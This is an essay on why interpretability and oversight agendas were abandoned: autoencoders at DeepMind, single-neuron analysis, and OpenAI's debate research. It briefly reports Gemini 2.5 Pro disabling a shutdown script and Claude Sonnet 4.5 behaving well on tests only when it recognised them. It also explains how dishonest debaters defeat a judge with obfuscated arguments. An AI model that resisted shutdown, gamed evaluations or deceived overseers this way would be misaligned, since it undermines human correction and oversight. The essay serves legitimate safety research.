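Kantamneni and colleagues also found that autoencoders' early successes tended to disappear once they improved the methods they were comparing against. Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that used the whole prompt instead of only its last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, autoencoders' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a linear method that could also use the whole prompt, and the share fell to 8.7%.

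Their comparison of eight autoencoder designs may be the most relevant to what DeepMind had been doing. Newer designs were better at reconstruction but showed no statistically significant improvement in probing under normal conditions. This is fairly direct evidence against spending another year on autoencoder design.

Smith and colleagues cited two more negative results. Farrell and colleagues had found autoencoders less effective than existing methods at making a model forget hazardous knowledge, and Wu and colleagues had got disappointing results when using autoencoders to steer a model's behaviour. Around the same time, Apollo Research found that linear probes detected deception better than autoencoder probes did.

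Some of these parallel studies were not fully independent of the DeepMind team. Nanda was the senior author of the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Rajamanoharan advised on it. Arthur Conmy, another member of the team, co-wrote the paper by Farrell and colleagues. The studies by Wu and colleagues and by Apollo Research seem to have involved nobody from DeepMind. Kantamneni and colleagues also ran their main experiments with the same family of autoencoders as the DeepMind test, Gemma Scope, on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B. A fault in Gemma Scope could have affected both, although they repeated their core results on a Llama model with another group's autoencoders. On the other hand, people who had spent a year on autoencoders had little reason to want them to perform badly.

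Smith and colleagues accepted that any one failure was weak evidence, since nobody yet knew which tasks suited autoencoders. But they argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods. The successes they knew of mostly involved rather contrived tasks. They thought the field's large investment had made sense mainly because autoencoders might transform interpretability, which now looked unlikely. They still expected to use autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour.

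### The December 2025 account

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced a much bigger change. The team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and turned to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They recommended that researchers start from a problem that matters for making artificial general intelligence go well, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. They advised those who start from curiosity instead to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for such a task to check their findings.

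One of their examples was a study of why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied. The team ended the investigation there, without examining the model's internals.

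They gave several reasons for the change:

- Models had become far more capable. They now showed behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when someone was testing them, and researchers had become better at training models with known flaws to practise on.
- Existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools.
- Progress towards full reverse-engineering had been disappointing, both in their own work and in other people's. The reconstruction error of autoencoders, for instance, showed no sign of going away.
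- They wanted research to pay off within about ten years, and preferably sooner, in case powerful AI arrived in two to five.

They added that the strongest argument was simply that the new approach seemed to work.

The two accounts agree closely on autoencoders alone. In both, the team considers them useful for exploration but not useful enough to justify the effort going into them. In the December account, Nanda and colleagues added that they had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by tracking reconstruction and sparsity instead of practical tasks.

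Most of the other new reasons concern the larger decision, and some came too late to have influenced the earlier one to downgrade autoencoders. The first case study in Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after publication, was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had not misbehaved on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did not do better. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after the DeepMind team had downgraded autoencoders.

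The appeal of other projects was probably a reason from the start, though. Smith and colleagues ended their explanation with a list of what the team planned to do instead: compare models before and after training, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason before answering. The December account presents the same sort of work as a new opportunity. This reason did grow stronger as the decision expanded and new models appeared, but the team had also said less about it at first, mentioning the projects only as plans.

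### What caused the decision

The order of events, one of the seven checks for testing an announced reason, supports the team's stated reason. Farrell and colleagues' result dates from 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues' from February 2025, and the team had its own result before its announcement. The team had also set up the project to find out whether autoencoders were worth pursuing, and largely the same people ran the test and decided how to respond to the result.

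The usual rival explanations do not fit well. The old approach had not lost a champion, since Nanda was still in charge and six of the eight signatories of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had also signed the earlier post. There is no sign that money was short, and another post announced Gemma Scope 2 three weeks after the December announcement. Nanda and colleagues said they had a lot of autonomy and denied that they had changed course to prove themselves useful to Google. Employees would probably say so in either case, but critics of the old approach outside the AI companies had long recommended something similar.

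Fashion is harder to rule out. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, describes a general loss of confidence in 2024 and 2025. The mood changed, but the post gives reasons for the change: features turned out to be vaguer than they had looked, and different teams got different results from the same model. A longtime sceptic who commented on the December account thought fashion had instead favoured the approach, and blamed "genius worship" for keeping it dominant for years. If the sceptic is right, fashion better explains why so many people took up autoencoders than why DeepMind stopped.

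Smith and colleagues defined success as beating the simpler method, or coming close to it in an interestingly different way, but they did so in the same post as the results. There is no stopping criterion dated before the results, so it is hard to be sure what they would have done after a good result. Most likely the team would have kept a substantial effort on autoencoders in 2025 and moved some of it to work on reasoning models anyway. The test results seem to have been a real cause of the downgrade, and the new opportunities seem to have affected how far it went and what replaced it.

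### Objections to the pragmatic turn

The team had dropped autoencoders because they did not beat simple methods on practical tasks. Its new approach can hardly fail by that standard, since researchers start with simple methods and use whichever method works. Nobody can yet run the harder test of whether success on today's tasks will make future systems safer. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that success on a task can stop reflecting progress toward the real goal. For instance, a lie detector that only catches a model writing that it should lie would score well but miss strategic deception.

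Critics in the discussion that followed mostly worried about what the approach would leave out. One argued that asking for a path to impact steers people away from important science, because nobody could have said in advance what Newton's or Darwin's work would lead to. This critic wanted more research aimed at understanding intelligence itself, and feared that pragmatic interpretability might end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians. Another participant answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that several of these together could prevent a catastrophe. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, replied separately in *In Defense of Curiosity*. Nanda and colleagues had already conceded that some researchers in the field should follow their curiosity, and reported that their team disagreed about how many.

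A third commenter pointed out that methods which work on current models may stop working on more capable ones. There is now some evidence of this for the method that solved the shutdown puzzle. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that continues, researchers will learn less from reading what a model writes and will need more tools for examining its internals, which could be linear probes as easily as autoencoders.

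Lindsey also reported that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts, had shifted substantially towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. The similarity is only weak evidence that DeepMind was right, because the two teams read each other's work and influence each other.

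### What the 2026 evidence adds

Korznikov and colleagues, none of whom work at DeepMind, asked whether the usual scores can show that an autoencoder has found real features. They first made artificial activations, so they knew which features each one contained. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, built from about 20 of 3,200 possible features. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

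The low figure does not apply to every design. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while the other three designs found almost none. So the problem was solvable, and the choice of design mattered a great deal. This seems to conflict with the finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that newer designs hardly helped, although that finding came from real models.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma 2 2B while restricting what they could learn. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. This version scored close to normal autoencoders on how well a language model could describe the latents (0.87 against 0.90), on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing specific facts (0.73 against 0.72).

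That version was only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could meet this requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it had learned. Two unrelated directions among 2,304 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Results were more mixed when the researchers fixed the directions completely. Probing was still as good at one setting, at 0.70 for both, but editing fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variation explained dropped from 0.85 to 0.58. Training therefore does seem to find something, even if some popular scores barely reflect it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of autoencoders themselves.

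For DeepMind, this evidence is more relevant to 2024 than to 2025. It supports the team's later view that they had been measuring the wrong thing, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features. It does not show whether a better design could succeed.

Anthropic kept using autoencoders. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* called them a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour. Its researchers typically start from a transcript of a model doing something worrying, look for the important latents, and use these to investigate further. They also complained that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax and other irrelevant details.

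The researchers tried to reduce the clutter by averaging activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, where a model answered a number puzzle incorrectly, the most active latents of a normal autoencoder were about arithmetic and digits, while those of the averaged version were about incorrect answers in number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged latents as a description 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out the right turn from a set of ten (74%, against 95% for the normal latents).

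This use is compatible with DeepMind's conclusion because it is discovery rather than detection. DeepMind's researchers had similar successes. In one project they supervised, a team studying false answers came across latents that were active when a model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. Changing those latents could make the model invent an answer or say that it did not know. The team had not set out to find these latents, so it would not have trained a probe for them.

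The test results therefore give good support for what the team actually cut in 2025, which was research on improving autoencoders by the old measures. They give much less support for dropping autoencoders as a way of finding the unexpected, because the DeepMind test hardly applied to that use and the team did not claim that autoencoders had failed at it. The case for that use is still incomplete, however. In the discussion of Smith and colleagues' results, one participant noted that it was still unclear whether autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that need fewer resources, including ones that don't use the model's internals. Poor results from one family of tools are only part of the case for the December decision to give up full reverse-engineering. The rest depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive and what else the researchers could be doing, which tests of autoencoders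 can't settle.

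## Reading single neurons: given up in the early 2020s, taken up again in 2026

Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because researchers had given up on a simpler approach, reading a network's own neurons one at a time. Most stopped in the early 2020s because the neurons looked like arbitrary mixtures. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata had helped produce that evidence at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire.

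### The neuron for cats and cars

A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a single number, its activation. Researchers interpret a neuron by looking at the images or texts that activate it most, much as they interpret an autoencoder's latents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, early work on visualising image models mostly looked at individual neurons, before researchers began to map what many neurons represent together.

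In 2020 Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published a study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google had built in 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to respond to several unrelated things. The team also found a circuit, or set of connected neurons, that seemed to spread the concept of a car across a group of dog-detecting neurons. They thought the network was storing the concept there so that later neurons could recover it, and they called this superposition. In the model's last layer, they found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret.

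### How two neurons could represent five concepts

Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the hypothesis with two neurons that represent five concepts, including dog, apple and heart.

Each concept can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, with 72° between neighbouring arrows. Neuron A's activation is the arrow's horizontal coordinate, and neuron B's is the vertical coordinate. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of that concept's arrow and adds the two results.

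- If only a dog is present, the check gives 1 for dog, 0.31 for each neighbouring concept and −0.81 for the other two. A cut-off of 0.5 correctly picks out the dog.
- Suppose that a dog and a heart are present, and apple lies between them on the circle. The two arrows add up to one that points at apple, with length 0.62. The check gives 0.62 for apple and only 0.19 for dog and heart, so the network detects an apple that isn't there and misses the other two.

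A network can tolerate such errors if they are rare. If each concept is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 2% of the cases where any is present.

Neuron A is hard to interpret because it goes up for three of the five concepts and down for the other two. If the dog's arrow is horizontal, A's activations are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 as we go round the circle. The grouping means nothing, because the network would work equally well with the concepts in another order. If real networks are like this, studying neurons directly is nearly hopeless until someone has untangled the concepts.

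### Why most researchers stopped

Elhage and colleagues reported that clean neurons seemed to be rare in large language models. Anthropic also tried to train models with cleaner neurons. According to *Anthropic's SoLU*, a forum summary of that work, changing the neurons to penalise superposition made the model worse. The researchers restored its performance with an extra normalisation step, and the neurons were still easier to read, but they came to suspect that this step had let superposition back in through the smaller activations.

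In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI tested neurons on a much larger scale. GPT-4 read texts that activated each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real values. By the project's most generous measure, which required a score above 0.7, only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons had a good explanation.

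*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), published that October, reported similar findings and concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". In a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The paper made sparse autoencoders popular. In July 2024, a contributor to the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes its research, wrote that superposition had seemed the most important open problem in the area a year earlier.

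Cammarata left OpenAI in 2023, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*, and a champion's departure is a common alternative explanation for why an agenda was dropped. But the theory and much of the evidence predated the departure, and researchers elsewhere had also turned away from neurons. Cammarata has described feeling "pessimistic" about progress when leaving interpretability, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. The poor results may therefore have contributed to the departure, and the departure probably didn't cause the poor results.

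A few people never stopped studying single neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of neurons from 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025.

### The return to neurons in 2026

Arora and colleagues reopened the question in January 2026, nine months before Cammarata's essay. They traced which parts of a language model produced a given behaviour, and found that explanations using neurons were as sparse as those using autoencoder features, meaning they could leave out about as much of the model. jeybird248, in *Literature Review*, attributes this to their use of individual neurons' activations instead of the layer's combined output, and to a better way of estimating how much each neuron contributed. They also avoided the errors that an autoencoder makes when it reconstructs activations. Their result is easier to interpret than most later ones because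 it compares neurons and autoencoders on the same task.

Cammarata went back to the original examples and read the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. It also fires for fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata said it took about five seconds to see this, after thousands of hours spent studying the model. A 30 October revision to the essay clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

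One circuit had seemed to hide a car feature among dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks it did not, because no later neuron uses that combination. It was the only such circuit the 2020 team showed, and Cammarata knows of no other.

The stronger evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Cammarata blames the messy last layer on flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools for examining it. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition results from having too few neurons, neurons in the smaller versions should have mixed more unrelated things together. Instead, they covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This tested a prediction, which makes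 it stronger evidence than a common shape found in a set of pictures after the fact. The test only covered image models, however, so the case for language models needs other evidence.

Cammarata's alternative theory is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each building on an earlier one. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of this process might well call the neuron polysemantic.

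In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two are counted separately.

Two more detailed studies appeared in November. Tigges and colleagues, all at Goodfire and including Cammarata, studied the neurons of another Qwen model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero, the model's average prediction error, or loss, rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. The team also removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired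 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

In the other study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined how neurons affect a model's output. A neuron in a language model adds one fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the running state that later layers use. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name John both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates did not mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

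### Whether 1.7% and 90% measure the same thing

They do not. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thought the work was solid but said that it did not show a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. The main figures differ in the model, the unit and the standard:

| Work | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | All neurons in GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose explanation predicted their activations well | 1.7% |
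| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Sampled cases in open models | Cases where a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or less |

The first two rows are the most useful to compare because both concern GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports the 70% figure for a random sample of 500 neurons, which Cammarata examined using modern AI tools. Chance would shift a figure from a sample that size by only about four percentage points either way. The model has not changed since 2023, so the difference must come from better tools or a different standard.

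The standard certainly became easier to meet. In 2023 an explanation had to predict how strongly a neuron would fire on each token, and an explanation that captures a neuron's main function can still predict this poorly. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. "The Titanic" might have been a poor explanation of this neuron by the 2023 standard, but by the 2026 standard the neuron has one main function with some offshoots.

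Better tools also mattered, though these figures don't show how much. In one recent model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr", but also on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali, and at first took it for an arbitrary mixture. Once decoded and translated, the addresses and the Bengali turned out to contain "pr" as well. An AI agent can check this in moments, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 was given only a few texts and one attempt. Tools can still make a neuron look like a mixture when it isn't. One tool attributed several unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron because it examined only earlier text, and so missed that the neuron often fires when the next word is "boat".

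Separating the two causes would require scoring descriptions from today's agents with the 2023 method, on the same GPT-2 XL neurons. The prediction tests by Tigges and colleagues come closest so far, but they used a different model and mostly concern strong activations. Telling texts that activate a neuron from random ones is also fairly easy, since even a vague description would often be enough.

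The rise from 70% to 90% is even harder to interpret. Cammarata thinks that larger models learn narrower neurons, which would be easier to recognise. But counting poles would by itself raise the share if some neurons have one job on each side. Other methods give very different results. The agents in *NeuronScope* (2026) split each neuron into separate clusters of meaning and found about five per neuron in one layer of a Llama model. They might well have divided the Titanic neuron into shipwrecks, voyages and steam engines.

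### The objections

DeepMind's Neel Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thought the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

Cammarata largely concedes that the percentage depends on where one draws the line, and says that early reviewers wanted a rough number. The essay's main claim is that if things share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, researchers can study the neuron as it is, whether they count one meaning or three. Tigges and colleagues offer a more careful definition. They group a neuron's activations by which other parts of the network cause and use them, before asking whether the texts resemble each other. They found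 that most neurons had one such role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Nanda's other objection, which is more serious for safety, is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it, and that neurons can mean something in combination that none of them means alone. He imagined a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Cammarata acknowledged there that the importance of combinations was still an open question. But he has also argued that each neuron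 researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing, so the work should get easier as it goes on, though nobody has yet shown this for a whole language model.

Reading single neurons is difficult partly because so many are involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person who could read all of those neurons would still have to work out what they were doing together.

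The same tests make the Goodfire result look less striking. For each token, the Qwen model runs a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts, plus one shared expert that is always on. Tigges and colleagues removed activations only from the experts selected for each token, and kept about 7.8% of those experts' activations. Counting the shared expert, about 18% of the model's active neurons remained. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next.

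testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, pointed out that people took up interpretability partly to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and that results like these depend on which texts the researchers use. An activation that barely affects the average loss could matter a great deal in a rare case. The weak activations that Goodfire set to zero are also where Anthropic's researchers had suspected superposition of hiding in their redesigned model.

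Neurons have at least proved useful for some safety tasks. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally performed better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. DeepMind's autoencoders had also performed worse than a trained classifier, so this result does not show that neurons would have done better in DeepMind's test. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviour that developers had deliberately hidden in a model.

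### Whether agreement kept the direction closed

The stated reason for giving up on neurons was almost certainly sincere. Researchers published what they found, and the results discouraged even people who had spent years studying neurons. But the 2023 test may not have justified that reason. If 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons do have one main meaning, at most 2.4% of those neurons passed. A neuron with one main meaning was then almost as likely to fail as a mixture, so failing was very weak evidence that a neuron was a mixture. This calculation depends on Cammarata's definition. For someone who wanted short explanations that predict activations accurately, the test was fair and most neurons failed it.

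Agreement seems to have kept people from re-examining the original examples. The cat-and-car neuron was repeatedly used as the standard illustration, and Cammarata had seen its images hundreds of times before asking what single thing they might show. A commenter in the forum discussion *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already suggested that a model's concepts might be simple but unfamiliar, so a researcher who glanced at a few examples could easily miss them. Cammarata had also described something like recursive generalisation in a 2021 paper, in a subsection that people forgot.

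Between 2020 and 2023, separate groups studying different networks kept finding neurons they could not explain, so the field was not relying on a single example. But their tests were less independent than they seemed, because most judged a neuron by the inputs that activated it most, often after only a quick look at those inputs. If that method misses what a neuron contributes to the output, as it did with the neuron for John, repeating it on another model will produce the same mistake.

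The consensus against reading single neurons probably did more harm after 2023, once autoencoders had drawn most of the attention and it was worth comparing them directly with neurons. But a retest in 2024 might also have failed, since Arora and colleagues needed an improved method for their comparison, and Goodfire relied on AI agents that did not exist when the field turned away from neurons. With the tools they had, researchers had reasonable grounds to stop in 2023, but much weaker grounds for a claim about how networks work.

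## AI safety via debate: OpenAI stops and others continue

The researchers who gave up on single neurons published their reasons, but OpenAI gave less explanation for ending its work on debate, a way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Its researchers found a serious flaw in the method in 2019 and 2020, and by spring 2021 the people who had led the work had left OpenAI or moved to other work. Either could explain why OpenAI stopped. Geoffrey Irving, who came up with debate, has kept working on it elsewhere, so there are now more than five years of later evidence about the flaw.

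### How debate is meant to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI agents to argue against each other in a zero-sum game. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge may know far less than either agent, but if one agent lies, an equally knowledgeable opponent should be able to expose the lie, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

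Debate is mainly a training method. Beth Barnes, who worked on it at OpenAI, said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that one transcript is weak evidence for an answer, because the losing side may have argued badly. The hope is that a model trained to win many debates will learn to give answers it could defend.

The judge can assess a whole argument by checking one step. Suppose an answer depends on 1,000 steps and one of them is false. An opponent who knows which one can point to the half of the argument that contains it, then to the half of that half, and so on. After ten choices, one step remains for the judge to check. If the opponent had every reason to find a false step and the last step is sound, the judge can trust the rest without reading it.

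Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Without debate, a judge with limited time can handle problems in the class NP, where the judge can quickly confirm an answer once someone supplies the right proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class that is thought to be much larger and includes problems such as working out who wins certain board games if both sides play perfectly.

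"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it.

### OpenAI's experiments with people

OpenAI tested whether debate would work on harder questions by using people in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the experiments from the second half of 2019. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. One problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes.

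The team also said what would count as a negative result. Ideally it would be a clearly defined problem that made debate impossible for at least some kinds of question, but a dishonest strategy that reliably won would also count. They did not promise to stop working on debate if they found either.

The first debates went badly, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The team therefore made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before. Dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguous words. For example, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it, and they used whichever meaning supported the disputed claim.

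Cross-examination was added to stop debaters from changing what they meant by earlier statements. With AI debaters, one can save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement and later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about the later debate, so it can't pick whichever meaning has become convenient. Human debaters could only approximate this. Another new rule made debaters give up a little of their score to choose which claim to examine next, so that choosing would be worthwhile only for a debater who expected to find a mistake.

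### One false step in a thousand

The team could not fix the next problem. Barnes had come across an early form of it while arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was confident that the water had to travel equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Barnes couldn't find the mistake in a plausible argument, based on the physics of flowing water, that one pipe would squirt further.

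*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 plausible steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows by other means that the conclusion is wrong, and can truthfully say that the argument contains a flaw. But when asked where the flaw is, the honest debater can only answer that each step has a 99.9% chance of being right.

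If the judge checks 100 steps of a 1,000-step argument at random, the chance of finding the one flaw is 10%. If the honest debater repeatedly halves the argument and guesses which half contains the flaw, all ten guesses must be right, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. Debate is efficient here only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is.

The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. A dishonest debater can also respond to 1,000 true steps by claiming that there must be a flaw somewhere. Flawed and sound arguments then look almost the same to the judge, who sees a long argument, an opponent who doubts it, and no mistake in any of the steps examined. The judge must either trust such arguments and accept falsehoods, or side with the doubter and reject true answers that need a long argument.

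Barnes and Christiano allowed two exceptions. The argument may be short enough to check, or it may be robust, meaning that the conclusion is wrong only if many steps are false. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be false for the conclusion to be wrong, checking 30 at random would find a false one about 96% of the time.

They also described a way to build an obfuscated argument. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but the debater doesn't need to know which. The debater then defends each in a similar way, by splitting it into two more claims. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

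The earlier proofs avoided the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power, which covers a much smaller class of problems than PSPACE.

As far as the researchers could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. But they were a small group testing their own rules, and they had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. Barnes admitted to AXRP that they hadn't robustly shown the problem by experiment and that other people need not be convinced, but was still pessimistic. Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier. The new finding was that people could exploit the problem in ordinary language, without special mathematics. This is good evidence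 that debate can't verify everything a model knows, but much weaker evidence that it isn't worth using.

### Why OpenAI stopped

The main dates are these:

- **3 May 2018.** OpenAI announces debate.
- **Second half of 2019.** The team runs its experiments with people. Irving is one of four main researchers, and the team already lists overlong arguments as its next problem.
- **23 December 2020.** Barnes and Christiano publish their account of obfuscated arguments, the last write-up of these experiments. They thank Irving for feedback but do not list him as a researcher on the project.
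- **April 2021.** Barnes, still at OpenAI, no longer works on debate. Christiano has left and is starting a research organisation.
- **July 2022.** Irving is leading a team at DeepMind. Asked what happened to debate, he replies in AXRP's *16* (2022) that he is still working towards it.

Barnes later left OpenAI as well and founded METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

The December 2020 update doesn't announce an end to OpenAI's work on debate or give an official reason for stopping. The closest it comes to a reason is Barnes and Christiano's view that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be a better way to investigate the remaining questions than more experiments with people. That is a reason to end one kind of experiment, but not the whole agenda.

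The finding is a plausible reason that Barnes and Christiano moved on from debate. It came before they left, and it closely matched the team's earlier description of a negative result. Barnes also told AXRP that no change to the debate rules would fix the problem.

However, imitative generalisation, the idea that Barnes and Christiano were considering next, was no closer to working. In this method, a model turns what it has learned from data into instructions that people can read and judge. If every husky in the training pictures stood on snow, for example, a person could reject the rule "snow means husky" before anyone relied on it. Barnes said that they had no version that seemed likely to work, and they meant it to fill a gap in debate, not to replace it. Irving has since argued that obfuscated arguments threaten any method in which models help to supervise themselves. Such arguments were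 therefore a weak reason to prefer another such method to debate.

The departures, unlike the finding, explain why OpenAI did not pursue the theory and machine-learning experiments that the update had recommended. By spring 2021 neither Irving nor Christiano was there to lead them, and Barnes was doing other work. As the study of life scientists who died mid-career found, work can decline after a leader goes even when nobody has new reasons to doubt it. Irving's absence alone did not end the project, since others were still working on it in 2020, and the disappointing result may have influenced what Christiano and Barnes did next. Most likely, the finding ended the experiments with people, and the departures left nobody to take up the recommended work. Irving knew about the finding and still did that kind of work elsewhere.

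### Later protocols

In the original design the judge only listened, but by 2022 Irving had come to think it obvious that people needed to ask questions and explain what they had understood. His team had also trained a model to support its claims with quotations, so that a debate could end in facts the judge could look up. He had still not built the full system, and thought most of the major uncertainties remained.

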